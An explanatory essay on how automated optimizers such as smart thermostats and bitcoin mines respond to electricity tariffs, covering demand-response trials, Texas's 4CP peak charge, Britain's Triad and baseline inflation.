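# How automated optimizers exploit price rules designed for human behaviour

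## Why price rules depend on how people behave

A price rule is any tariff, fee, refund, subsidy or allocation formula that turns measured behaviour into a payment. Electricity tariffs, road tolls and rebates for using less water in a drought are all price rules. The right numbers to put in a rule depend on what people will do once it applies to them. A calibrated rule is one whose numbers are based on an estimate of that response.

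For a long time, people responded to price rules themselves, with limited time to spend on them. Some of the response now comes from thermostats that read the hourly price, or from firms that let a program time their power use. An optimizer is software, or a firm using software, that chooses actions to minimise a bill or maximise a payment under a given rule. It can make a rule fail while complying with it, by responding in a way the designer did not expect. Most of the evidence comes from electricity, where meters record hourly use and automatic devices have operated under real tariffs since at least 2011.

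### Recovering a fixed cost

An electricity network has costs that hardly depend on how much power flows through it in a given year, such as the wires and the debt that paid for them. The network company recovers these costs by adding a charge to each unit it delivers. The usual unit is the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. The arithmetic is a single division:

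rate = cost to recover ÷ units billed

Suppose the company must recover $10 million a year and its customers used 100 million kWh last year. The rate comes out at 10 cents. But the units that matter are next year's, and the rate itself affects them. If customers react to the new charge by using 5% less, the company bills 95 million kWh and collects $9.5 million, half a million short, while the wires cost what they always did. A designer who sees this coming divides by 95 million instead and charges a little over 10.5 cents. (Strictly, the higher rate will put people off slightly more, so the designer has to hunt for the rate at which the sum closes.)

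Let *r* be the rate, *C* the cost and *b*(*r*) the behaviour that the designer has seen in people facing a rate like *r*, here the number of units they use. The designer picks *r* so that *r* × *b*(*r*) = *C*. This choice depends on a guess, because the designer has to estimate *b*(*r*) from past bills or a trial.

An optimizer replaces *b*(*r*) with its best response, *b*\*(*r*), which is the available pattern of use with the lowest bill after allowing for the discomfort the customer will accept. The company then collects *r* × *b*\*(*r*). If the best response is 75 million kWh, the 10.5-cent rate brings in about $7.9 million. No customer has cheated, and the designer did the division correctly but used the wrong figure for electricity use.

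The estimate *b*(*r*) usually includes three assumptions about people. One is that they seldom look at the price. In Ontario, for example, more than 90% of households pay time-of-use prices, which differ by time of day on a fixed timetable and have been the default since 2012. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) followed thermostat owners through the set-up of a new feature that asked about their tariff. Of the enrolled owners who named their electricity supplier, only 61% said they were on time-of-use prices. Some of the others may have opted out of these prices, but probably not many.

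The designer also counts on people acting slowly. Even a household that notices a price may take months to change a habit, or wait until its water heater fails before buying a better one. A regulator who reviews the tariff once a year can keep up with these changes.

The third assumption is that people act independently. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 5% chance of switching something off at a given hour. If they decide separately, the number that do so will nearly always be between 450 and 550, and an engineer can plan for that. If they all run the same program on the same price, the average can still be 500 an hour, but with no households switching off in most hours and all 10,000 switching off in a few.

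### Lucas and Goodhart

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas criticised testing policies on statistical models of the economy. The numbers in such a model summarise decisions that people made under past policies. People choose what suits them under the policy they expect, so a new policy leads to new decisions, and the old numbers no longer describe how people behave. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". This is known as the Lucas critique. For a tariff designer, it means that an estimate of *b*(*r*) made under the old tariff may not hold under the new one. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so forecasters who kept re-estimating their models could do well in the short run. But he warned against relying on this, because some policy changes, such as an explicitly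 temporary tax surcharge, alter behaviour at once.

Goodhart's law comes from an episode at the Bank of England. Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues there found what looked like a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank reasoned that interest rates alone could control the amount of money, and used this as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending, which it did in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls putting the lesson into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who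 wants to use it for control.

Goodhart suggests that this happened because banks, newly free to compete, offered such high interest on large deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back into a bank. These loans and deposits inflated the statistics without anyone spending more. The borrowers were exploiting prices much as an automated optimizer would, but there were few of them because finding and using such a gap took skill and connections.

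### The cost of responding

Most people ignore small gains, and they have good reason to. In the simplest model, a person responds to a price only if *s*, the amount they save by responding on one occasion, is greater than *e*, the value they place on the attention, time and trouble it takes.

In demand response programmes, a utility pays or charges customers so that they use less electricity at chosen times. Suppose it offers a household two dollars to cut its use by 30% between five and eight this evening. Someone has to read the message, turn down the heaters, delay the laundry and remember to put everything back afterwards. If that takes ten minutes and the person values an hour at $20, the effort is worth $3.33 to them, so they ignore the offer. They would also ignore three dollars, but would act for four. A designer who tests only modest rewards may therefore see almost no response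 and conclude that people do not care about money, when the offers were too small to justify the effort.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (*Centralized vs Decentralized Demand Response*, 2024) make the same argument about real programmes, which they compare to "picking up pennies". Each event is worth little to a household, but the total across all households may be worth a lot to the grid.

When a program does the work, *e* falls to a cent or less, and the two-dollar offer is worth taking every time. With three such events a month, a household that used to ignore them all collects $72 a year. Savings too small for a person to bother with also become worthwhile. Twenty cents a day, for example, comes to about $73 a year. A designer who set the reward at two dollars, expecting a few keen households to respond, now owes it to every household with the program.

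A program can turn down the heating without any effort from the owner, but the house still gets colder, and the owner must first get the program. *Welfare Effects of Home Automation Technology with Dynamic Pricing* (Bollinger and Hartmann, 2015) describes home automation as a fixed investment that eliminates the cost of each later response. That investment used to be a serious obstacle. A later version of the work, *Information versus Automation and Implications for Dynamic Pricing* (Bollinger and Hartmann, 2018), puts the price of an automated thermostat at $250 and its benefit to a household that already had price information at $27 for the summer of 2011, which means about nine years to break even. For someone who already owns a suitable device, though, the investment may be no more than a software update and a few taps on a phone.

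### What automation did in field trials

The cleanest test of the effort-cost model is *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study run in Canada with a large electric utility from February 2022 to June 2023. Of 1,661 eligible households, about 1,000 took part. Of these, 603 joined one of three paid programmes, and the rest served as comparison groups that never received an offer. (The 2024 draft gave different figures: about 1,650 participants over 18 months.)

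Roughly three times a month, each paid household was notified of a three-hour "peak event" 21 hours ahead and again two hours ahead. A normal event paid C$1, C$2 or C$3 for cutting use by 10%, 30% or 50%. The researchers measured the cut from a baseline, an estimate of what the household would otherwise have used, and kept the formula secret so that households couldn't inflate their baselines. Each household had its own random schedule of events, so at any hour the researchers could compare homes with an event to similar homes without one, in the same weather.

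The programmes differed in who had to act. In the manual programme, people went round the house switching things off. In the app programme, the utility had fitted controllers to electric heaters, water heaters or car chargers, and people could turn those devices off from their phones. Households in the central programme had the same controllers, but the utility turned the devices off by default and households could press a button to stop it.

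| Programme | Who acts | Average cut in use during events |
|---|---|---|
| Central | The utility, unless the household objects | 26.3% |
| App | The household, by phone | 4.8% |
| Manual | The household, by hand | 5.3% |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because the equipment was identical. Having to press a button reduced the response by about four-fifths. Using the app instead of walking to the thermostat made no significant difference. In the central programme, people stopped the utility from switching a device only 4% of the time.

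On some evenings the rewards were higher, up to C$6 for a 50% cut, but households in all three programmes responded about as much as on ordinary evenings. The threshold model predicts this when both rewards are too small to be worth the effort for most people. However, this was not a strong test, because the higher reward added only one dollar for a 30% cut and nothing for a 10% cut. Bailey and colleagues accept that a much larger reward might have worked.

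Households in the app and manual programmes also responded more when they were paying attention. On event days when they opened the utility's app, they cut their use by about 6%, against about 2% when they did not. In the central programme, the cuts were 25% and 22%. The few households that did very well without central control spent time on it; the best performers in the app programme opened the app on 61% of days. In a June 2026 presentation of the trial, also titled *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2026) report that 77% of households in the central programme had a clearly measurable response, against 17% in the app programme and 15% in the manual one. The 5% average therefore combines a large majority who did next to nothing with a small group who worked at it.

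The participants were volunteers who owned their homes and had at least one large controllable device, so the 26% cut should not be generalized to a whole city. The software also worked for the utility, so the trial did not test whether a program would look for weaknesses in a price rule. It measured only how much less people respond because responding is a nuisance. A designer who calibrated a tariff on the manual households would expect a cut of about 5%. If a fifth of those households handed control to the software and achieved the 26% cut, the average would rise to about 9%, even though neither the price nor people's preferences had changed.

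Bollinger and Hartmann analyse a trial from the summer of 2011, in which a utility in the southern United States randomly assigned 2,210 households to different tariffs and devices. Some households could look up prices on a website, some had a display in the home, and some had a thermostat that responded to the price automatically. In "critical" hours, which the utility could call at two hours' notice, the price rose to 46 cents per kWh, more than five times the flat rate that the comparison group paid. Households with only the website or the display cut their use in those hours by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatts. Those with the automatic thermostat cut it by about 1.15 kilowatts, from an average of 3.7.

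The thermostat homes also responded faster. When the price jumped at two in the afternoon on weekdays, their use dropped abruptly, while use in the other homes fell gradually over the following hours. Bollinger and Hartmann then compared hours with similar underlying demand but different prices. The price made a significant difference in 15 of 16 comparisons for households with thermostats and in 5 of 16 for households with the display. People without automation mostly responded to being on the tariff, by settling into using less whatever the price was that day.

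The tariffs in this trial also show how such a response affects a calibrated rule. The utility had set them so that average bills would stay about the same if nobody changed their habits. The flat rate was 8.4 cents, rising to 9.68 for heavy users. The time-of-use tariff charged 4.2 cents for most of the week and 23 cents on weekday afternoons. Excluding the rare critical hours, a household with the comparison group's average consumption would have paid about $36 a week on the flat rate and $33 on the time-of-use tariff, which is reasonably close. A household with the thermostat group's average consumption would have paid about $28 on the time-of-use tariff. Part of that $5 difference is the cost of power that the utility no longer had to supply at the most expensive time of day, but the utility still has to recover any part that used to pay for wires.

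Blonz and colleagues studied what happened in Ontario homes when automation removed the effort of responding to electricity prices. In 2019, the thermostat company Ecobee added a feature that cools the house a little before the expensive hours and lets it warm up during them. The researchers encouraged a random group of owners to enrol and compared them with owners who received no encouragement. Where the feature was active, it cut the running time of the air conditioner's compressor in the peak period by about 44 minutes a day, or 88%, which saved between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day. These households had faced the same prices for years and had owned a programmable thermostat for at least the past twelve months, but had not made these savings on their own.

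### Overrides and willing customers

Automation saves less when people override it. Brandon and colleagues (2022) found that people overrode an early generation of smart thermostats often enough to wipe out much of the expected saving, and Bailey and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to rely too much on such devices. But the Ontario households overrode their thermostats on only about 5% of summer days, and hardly any of them turned the new feature off.

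Blonz and colleagues point to the tariff as one difference. Brandon's households paid the same price at all hours, so accepting a cooler or warmer house saved them no more at one time than at another. In Ontario the thermostat acted when electricity was expensive, and two-thirds of the households were typically out during those hours and felt no discomfort. That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in the generation of thermostat and the kind of customer, and neither settles which difference mattered most. The override studies do establish that discomfort limits *b*\*(*r*) wherever a person has to live with the result, but this limit doesn't apply to a battery in a garage or a water heater with enough hot water in it.

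Evidence also suggests that people can respond strongly on their own. Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein (2026), in *Critical Peak Rewards*, studied a British programme that paid customers to use less electricity during 16 events in the winter of 2023–24. Their sample covered 2.7 million customers, far more than any other trial discussed here. Those who opted in to events cut their use by 23.1%, almost as much as the Canadian households under central control. But opting in takes effort, and the customers who did so were presumably those who found the reward worth the trouble. The programme was also expensive, costing the system operator an average of £2,325 per megawatt-hour saved, or more than £2 per kWh. The response was larger in homes with batteries, heat pumps or electric cars, where a single device can shift a lot of electricity use at once.

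## Avoiding charges set at the system's peak

The network company in the earlier example spread its fixed cost over every unit its customers used. Many American grids instead recover part of their fixed cost from large customers through a coincident peak charge, which divides that part in proportion to how much each customer was using when demand across the whole system was highest. The reasoning is that engineers build lines and substations to cope with the busiest hours, so a factory that runs at full capacity on the hottest afternoon of the year adds more to the cost of the network than one that runs at night.

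Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, write the charge like this:

*cᵢ* = *C* · *xᵢ*(*t*\*) / *S*(*t*\*)

Here *cᵢ* is customer *i*'s bill, *C* is the total cost to recover, and *t*\* is the interval in which the system's demand peaked. *xᵢ*(*t*\*) is customer *i*'s demand in that interval, and *S*(*t*\*) is total demand. If *C* is $1 billion and a steelworks accounts for 1% of demand at the peak, it pays $10 million. If it is shut during that interval, it pays nothing, even if it ran at full power for the rest of the year.

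The shares always add up to one, so the other customers pay whatever one customer avoids, and the network company can't fall short as it did in the earlier example.

### Four quarter-hours in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. The charge there is called 4CP, for "four coincident peaks". It is based on the 15-minute interval with the highest grid demand in each month from June to September. A customer's average use over those four intervals determines its transmission charge for the following year.

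Collins (2026), in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, presented ERCOT's board with a report by the consultants Charles River Associates, which lists the peaks of 2025. (A megawatt, or MW, is 1,000 kilowatts.)

| Month | Peak interval in 2025 | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| June | 19 June, 5:00 pm | 77,486 MW |
| July | 30 July, 5:00 pm | 81,908 MW |
| August | 18 August, 5:00 pm | 83,968 MW |
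| September | 4 September, 5:30 pm | 80,076 MW |

The average is 80,860 MW, so a customer that used 80.86 MW in all four intervals pays a thousandth of the transmission cost in 2026. A customer that used nothing for those 60 minutes avoids the charge.

All four peaks fell on weekdays at about the same time, but the day is hard to predict because each month has several hot afternoons on which demand comes close to the record. ERCOT settles the official interval only after the month has ended, so customers have to decide whether to shut down before anyone knows whether that interval will count.

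Large customers face this decision, as do the city-owned utilities and cooperatives that buy power for whole towns. Most households pay a flat rate per kilowatt-hour for transmission, so they gain nothing extra by switching off at the peak. Some utilities, though, run programmes that adjust household thermostats to lower the utility's own share of transmission charges.

### What one kilowatt is worth

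Chen, Sethuraman and Xu (2025), in *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving*, put the 2023 charge at about $67 per kilowatt. A customer that cuts its demand by one kilowatt in all four 15-minute intervals therefore saves about $67 on the next year's bill and gives up one kilowatt-hour of electricity. TheEnergyMag's *Texas' Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* reports that wholesale power cost about $25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, at the moment of highest demand in 2025. At that price, the customer saves more than 2,600 times what the electricity would have cost wholesale.

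Bitcoin mines are the customers best placed to avoid these charges. A mine is a warehouse of computers that earn bitcoin by running calculations, and its operator can stop them within minutes without spoiling anything. A mine that draws 100 MW, or 100,000 kilowatts, in all four intervals would pay $6.7 million at the 2023 rate. The actual charge depends on which company delivers the power. Charles River Associates cite an estimate by the energy company NRG of $10,000 to $21,000 per megawatt for each interval, or $4 million to $8.4 million a year for this mine. TheEnergyMag's figure of roughly $50,000 per megawatt a year gives $5 million.

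The savings are large enough that a firm can afford to hire people to watch the grid all summer. Software matters because customers must respond many times to catch one peak, and with software each response takes little extra work.

### Predicting the peak

*Maximizing On-Bill Savings through Battery Management Optimization* (2024), one of several recent works on forecasting, describes a program that generates many random but plausible versions of tomorrow's demand. The program estimates the chance of a new peak day as the share of versions in which tomorrow's demand exceeds that of the highest day so far. It estimates the chance that the peak will fall in a given hour as the share in which that hour has the highest demand.

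The customer then has to turn these chances into a decision. Dowling and Zhang (2019), in *Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, treat this as a choice that a customer makes again in every interval until the billing period ends. In the last interval, the answer is simple. Let *p* be the chance that this interval will set the peak, *k* the charge on a megawatt if it does, and *v* what the megawatt earns by running. The customer should switch it off if

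*p* × *k* > *v*

For the mine, *k* is about $16,750 per megawatt, a quarter of the yearly charge, because there are four intervals. Suppose the mine earns $40 per megawatt-hour after paying for its power. A quarter-hour of running is then worth $10 per megawatt, and the mine should shut down if the chance of a peak is above about 1 in 1,700. If it has to stay off for three hours to be safe, it gives up $120 per megawatt, and shutting down pays whenever the chance that the month's peak falls in those three hours is above 0.7%, as it is on almost any hot afternoon.

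The calculation is harder earlier in the period, because the customer must allow for later peaks and may not be able to change its use quickly. Dowling and Zhang trained a small neural network to make the choice from three numbers: the customer's current use, the highest system demand so far and the number of intervals left. In simulations, the network earned more than a simple rule that treated every candidate hour as equally likely to be the peak. A very high peak early on makes a higher one less likely later, so the customer can use electricity more freely afterwards.

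False alarms are therefore part of a sensible strategy. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of a similar charge in Ontario, where even with the best forecasts, customers had to cut their use ten or more times to avoid certain peaks. In Texas, the forecasting company Enverus issued peak-day alerts on nine days in July 2026, including the one real peak day, 22 July, according to its *Precision Power Forecasting* (2026). The bitcoin services company Luxor told its members to shut down on two consecutive days in early June 2026, when demand reached 81,300 MW and then about 80,000 MW. Both were almost certainly false alarms, because ERCOT (2026) gives a June high of 82,772 MW, on the 18th.

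Ten three-hour shutdowns a month for four months would stop the 100 MW mine for 120 hours, about 1.4% of the year, and reduce its consumption by 12,000 megawatt-hours. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the lost running time would cost $480,000, compared with a charge of $6.7 million. The mine would have to earn more than about $560 per megawatt-hour before the shutdowns cost more than they saved. These figures leave out wear on the machines from repeated stops and starts, which TheEnergyMag lists among the operators' concerns, but wear would have to be very expensive to make the shutdowns not worthwhile.

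People tire of false alarms, though. Dowling and Zhang note that grid operators send many warnings because a missed peak costs customers so much, and that customers respond less well as the warnings pile up. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* reports that in June 2024, after several days of alerts, most large customers thought the month's peak had come on Thursday the 27th. Hardly any of them cut their use on Sunday the 30th, which turned out to be the official peak. For a 100 MW mine, missing one of the summer's four peak intervals costs about $1.7 million. Grid Status, which sells a peak-tracking service, reckons that the customers it looked at still saved a great deal over the summer because they had cut their use in the other three. A program can respond to the ninth alarm just as it did to the first, so a rule whose revenue depends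 on customers tiring will raise less from automated ones.

### How much demand disappears

Chen and colleagues cite the 2023 report by ERCOT's market monitor, Potomac Economics, for a reduction of about 3,500 MW at the peaks. That is about 4% of the 83,600 MW of coincident peak demand they give for the 2023 charge.

The newer figures in the Charles River Associates report come from ERCOT's survey of demand-response programmes in the summer of 2024. On 24 days, customers cut their use by an average of 3,509 MW in the hour before 5 pm, when the official peak often falls. The largest cut was 4,949 MW. Nearly all of the reduction came from customers and programmes trying to avoid the 4CP charge. The consultants included only days with a cut of at least 2,500 MW, so the average applies to days when customers expected a peak and is too high for an ordinary summer afternoon.

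The response was probably smaller in 2025. The *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the region, describes that summer as mild and wet. It lists a maximum 4CP reduction of 1,500 MW and, separately, about 3,000 MW of demand response from cryptocurrency mining. These categories may not match those in the 2024 survey, so the figures don't establish a downward trend.

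ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) describes how its most flexible customers, about 3,700 MW of "large flexible load", behave on a typical summer day. From June to September, 50% of this load keeps running in the coincident peak hours and 15% in the hours of highest net load, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar farms. If these percentages apply to the full 3,700 MW, about 1,850 MW switches off in the coincident peak hours and about 3,150 MW in the hours of highest net load, which usually come in the evening.

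### Why the peak moves

A response this large can move the peak that customers are trying to predict. Suppose demand would have been 80,000 MW at 5:00 and 79,000 MW at 5:30, and everyone expects the peak at 5:00. If 3,500 MW switches off for half an hour around then, demand at 5:00 is only 76,500 MW and the peak moves to 5:30. Customers who came back on at 5:15 pay the full charge. They can protect themselves by staying off longer, but the peak can also move to another day. If everyone shuts down on a hot Thursday, demand may end up lower than on a slightly cooler Sunday when nobody does.

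ERCOT has to allow for this in its forecasts. Butler (2025) explains in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* that the grid operator's model of large flexible loads should predict when market participants expect the peak, because that is when the machines shut down. The model selects the 11 days with the highest demand from a window of past, recent and forecast days. If a coming day is among them, the model assumes that customers will respond as they did on earlier days when their response was strong.

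Batteries complicate the timing further. They charge when power is cheap and sell it when power is expensive. Texas solar farms now produce so much power that prices are often low in the late afternoon, even when demand is at its highest, and rise only as the sun goes down. Many batteries therefore charge during the hours when the coincident peak is likely. The official formula subtracts this charging from demand, but the live figure that most customers watched in 2024 included it.

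Grid Status found that 78% of the official peaks from 2016 to 2023 matched the highest interval in the live data. In June 2024, the official peak ranked only 33rd in that data. Customers expected the peak on a Thursday, when batteries were drawing more than 500 MW, but the official peak fell on a Sunday, when they were drawing 63 MW. After subtracting the batteries' draw, demand was 230 MW higher on the Sunday. A few bitcoin sites in Texas were each big enough that they alone could have moved the peak to another day.

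Battery charging then grew quickly. In 90% of intervals, it was at or below 600 MW in the first half of June 2024 and at or below 1,600 MW a year later. According to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026), ERCOT's public load figures have excluded battery charging since December 2025, which should bring them closer to the official measure. This may have reduced one source of confusion.

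The July 2026 peak shows how the incentive to cut demand can disappear partway through a month. Demand on 22 July broke the state's record by a wide margin. EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics agency, gives an hourly figure of 91,100 MW at 6 pm, and Grid Status gives a peak of 91,308 MW. Large customers had little reason to expect a higher peak before the end of the month, so they could run on hot afternoons without much risk, as Dowling and Zhang's model implies they should. Grid Status noticed that demand came closer to forecasts the following week and suggests the weaker incentive as one cause. Low prices also made it easier to keep running. Total demand including battery charging was higher on 30 July than on 22 July, but the charging did not count, so 22 July remained the peak.

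### When everyone avoids the same peak

Two recent models treat the charge as a game, in which each customer's best choice depends on what the others do. They reach different conclusions, mainly because one studies the outcome if customers' choices stabilize, while the other studies whether those choices stabilize.

Chen and colleagues consider two customers and two periods. Each customer pays a fixed price per unit for what it uses in whichever period turns out to be the peak. It can move some of its use to the other period, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount moved. In one example, the peak price is 1 per unit. Customer A uses 3 units early and 10 late, and moving *x* units costs it 0.1*x*². Customer B uses 6 early and 3 late, and moving *y* units costs it 0.2*y*². The table compares three outcomes.

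| | No response (early / late) | Each for itself (early / late) | Central plan (early / late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 3 / 10 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 4.33 / 8.67 |
| Customer B | 6 / 3 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 6.67 / 2.33 |
| Total demand | 9 / 13 | 11 / 11 | 11 / 11 |
| Peak charge | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Cost of moving | 0 | 1.68 | 0.27 |
| Total cost | 13 | 12.68 | 11.27 |

Left to themselves, the customers lower the peak from 13 to 11, as a central planner would, but they do it wastefully. Customer B uses most of its power early, so it moves 1.5 units into the busy late period to keep the peak there, while A moves 3.5 units out. They stop when each uses the same amount in both periods, because each then pays the same whichever period is the peak. The central plan moves much less demand, but it would not last, because B could shift a little demand to the late period, making that the peak, and cut the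 use it pays for from 6.67 units to about 2.33.

The total cost is 12.5% higher than under the central plan. The customers save 0.33 compared with doing nothing, whereas the plan would have saved them 1.73, so they lose more than four-fifths of the possible saving.

This loss depends on how flexible the customers are. When Chen and colleagues make it more expensive for B to move its demand, the extra cost falls to 9.4%. If moving demand is so expensive for both customers that they can't change which period is the peak, the loss disappears, because they can only move some demand out of the busy period. In a simulation based on the 136 participants in the 2024 Texas charge, the loss was mostly below 5%. The simulation had to use invented figures for how easily each customer could move its demand, so 5% is only a rough guide. The model also holds the price per unit fixed, whereas in Texas a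 lower total at the peak raises the price per unit, because the cost to recover stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues examine whether and how customers reach such an outcome. In their simplest example, two customers must each put all their use into one of two periods. Suppose each uses 100 MW and everyone else uses a total of 500 MW in each period. If both customers start in the first period, demand is 700 MW in that period and 500 MW in the second. Each sees that the second period is cheaper and moves, which raises demand there to 700 MW. Both then move back, and they keep switching together, so the peak never falls. If only one had moved, demand would have been 600 MW in each period.

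Now suppose each customer can divide its use between the periods and bases its plan on the other's average behaviour so far. After two rounds, each expects the other to use 50 MW in each period. Each then does best by using the same amount, because using more than 50 MW in either period would make that period the peak. Demand levels out at 600 MW.

The researchers tested both kinds of behaviour on ERCOT data from the peak day of 2023, with 5,000 MW of flexible demand divided equally among two to fifteen customers. Customers who responded immediately to the latest situation reduced the peak by 2.15% on average, while those who responded to the average of past behaviour reduced it by 5.53%. The immediate responders did worst when they had little spare capacity. When each could raise its use by only 20% above normal, the peak ended up 1.08% higher than with no response, but with more spare capacity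 they lowered it. Dividing the same flexible demand among more customers made little difference, so having many customers doesn't by itself prevent the problem if they all follow the same method.

The two models conflict less than their main results suggest. Chen and colleagues prove that customers reach the stable outcome if they adjust in small steps. They avoid a faster calculation method because it would overshoot as the peak switched between periods. People who change their plans a little each summer might adjust in small steps, but software that recalculates its best response every 15 minutes is closer to the second model's customers, who respond immediately. Both models simulate simplified customers, however, and in the real Texas data the charge still seems to lower the peak.

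A peak forecast can also become wrong when most of the market buys it, because customers then respond at the same times. Zhang and colleagues simulated customers who subscribe to a service that ranks the day's eight likeliest peak intervals. The customers shut down completely in the top two and cut their use by half in the third and in three of the remaining five, chosen at random. When every customer followed one service that ignored their response, the original peak fell, but this herding created new peaks close to the predicted intervals. A second service predicted how the first one's subscribers would respond and ranked the intervals that would become peaks as a result. The best outcome came when some customers used each service, because the two groups cut their use at different times.

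### The case for avoidance, and the hours it misses

There is a good argument that customers who avoid the peak are doing what the charge was designed to make them do. The rule puts a very high price on power at the busiest moment, and they respond by actually switching off their machines. If the network needs new lines because of peak demand, cutting that peak by 3,500 MW lets Texas build fewer of them, or build them later. On this view, a bitcoin mine that avoids the whole charge has earned its discount, and better forecasting software only makes the price signal more effective.

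The argument is strongest for lines not yet built. Much of the charge pays for existing lines, and switching off a mine for an hour does not reduce their cost. Zhang and colleagues warn that using a peak charge to recover such costs can distort the market, because customers give up power they would have bought at its market price. In 2025, the power they avoided at the busiest moment of the year cost about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A mine that shuts down at such a moment loses production even though there is plenty of electricity to run it.

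The Texas grid is also no longer under most strain when total demand peaks. Charles River Associates concluded in an April 2026 report that 4CP drives most demand response in the state but does not correspond to the highest peaks in net load. These usually come between 7 and 9 pm, when solar output has faded and people are still running their air conditioners. On the 24 days in 2024 when customers cut an average of 3,509 MW in the late afternoon, they cut only 1,331 MW during the hour of highest net load. On 20 June 2023, households in a sample of thermostat programmes used 25% less electricity than expected in the hour before 5 pm, but only about 3% less in the hour before 8 pm, when net load was highest.

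The consultants acknowledge that 4CP was not designed to meet the grid's operational needs. It divides the cost of transmission lines among users, while evening power shortages are mostly a problem of generation. The mismatch doesn't prove that 4CP is a bad way to pay for transmission, but it means Texas gives its strongest reward for using less electricity at a time when the reduction is not especially useful for keeping the lights on. Demand is also now growing in every season, which weakens the case for dividing the whole network's cost according to use on four summer afternoons. A 2025 law requires the state's utility commission to review the method and amend its rules by the end of 2026, and one proposal would use a peak from every month.

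ERCOT's profile of large flexible loads complicates the consultants' finding, because it shows these customers cutting more in the hours of highest net load than in the coincident peak hours. Power is often expensive in the evening, and Charles River Associates found that bitcoin mines shut down almost instantly when prices jump. An optimizer will cut demand at the useful time if the price rewards it. The profile implies an evening cut of about 3,150 MW from these customers alone, more than twice the average the consultants report for all customers. ERCOT's figure describes a typical summer pattern and the consultants' comes from a survey covering 24 days, so they need not agree, but the gap leaves the size of the evening response uncertain.

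From the 1990s, large electricity users in Britain paid a transmission charge based on their average demand in three half-hours between November and February, known as the Triad. These were the half-hours of highest demand, at least ten days apart, and the grid operator identified them only after the winter. Companies sold warnings of likely Triad half-hours, and factories cut their use or started their own generators on cold weekday evenings. In 2019 the energy regulator, Ofgem, decided that much of the charge was recovering costs that this behaviour did not reduce. In April 2023 that part became a fixed charge, which customers could not avoid by cutting their use during the Triad. A smaller part, which varies by region, still depends on the Triad.

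## Inflating the baseline in demand-response programmes

The Texan and British charges are based on metered consumption, but demand-response programmes often pay customers for electricity they did not use, which a meter cannot record. If a house used 4 kWh between five and eight one evening, the utility has to decide whether it would have used 5 or 6 without the reward. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (Zhou, Balandat and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a case of the fundamental problem of causal inference. The utility can observe what a customer did when offered a reward, but never what the same customer would have done at the same moment without one.

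The utility therefore pays for the difference between measured use and a baseline, usually the customer's average use at the same hours on recent days without an event:

*b* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

payment = *p* × (*b* − *q*)

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the customer's use on the last *n* ordinary days, *q* is its use during the event, and *p* is the reward per kilowatt-hour. If *q* is higher than *b*, the payment is zero.

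A baseline averaged from past days is often wrong, even if everyone is honest. A family can collect a reward because it was on holiday during an event, or because the event fell on a mild evening after two cold weeks. Zhou and colleagues call the part of a measured reduction that comes from such errors a "virtual reduction". Using data from Californian households and the state grid operator's ten-day average, they show that companies selling household reductions to the grid are paid for virtual ones. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, Wang and Tang (2020) cite a case study in which a utility gave back at least half its revenue in rebates solely because its baselines were inaccurate. Customers can also increase the error deliberately.

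### When it pays to use more

Suppose a customer uses one extra kilowatt-hour on one ordinary day and gets no benefit from it. This raises *b* by 1/*n*, and so raises the payment for a later event by *p*/*n*. The customer pays the retail price, *w*, for the extra electricity. If *m* is the number of events that the customer expects this day to count towards, the extra use is profitable when

*m* × *p* > *n* × *w*

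With one certain event, *m* is 1, so the reward for a kilowatt-hour has to be worth more than *n* days of extra electricity.

The Canadian experiment set each household's baseline at its average use over the last five weekdays. Bailey and colleagues calculate that the C$3 reward for a 50% cut came to C$1.11 per kilowatt-hour for an average household. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, using an extra kilowatt-hour on each of the five evenings costs 75 cents and raises the baseline by one kilowatt-hour, which earns C$1.11, a profit of 36 cents.

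But the households didn't know when the next event would come. A month had about 21 weekdays and three events, some in the morning and some in the evening. If two fell in the evening, a household that added a kilowatt-hour on each of the other 19 evenings would spend C$2.85 to earn C$2.22, losing 63 cents. One event a month usually had higher rewards, up to C$2.22 per kilowatt-hour, which could turn the loss into a profit of 48 cents, but few people would leave a heater running every evening for that.

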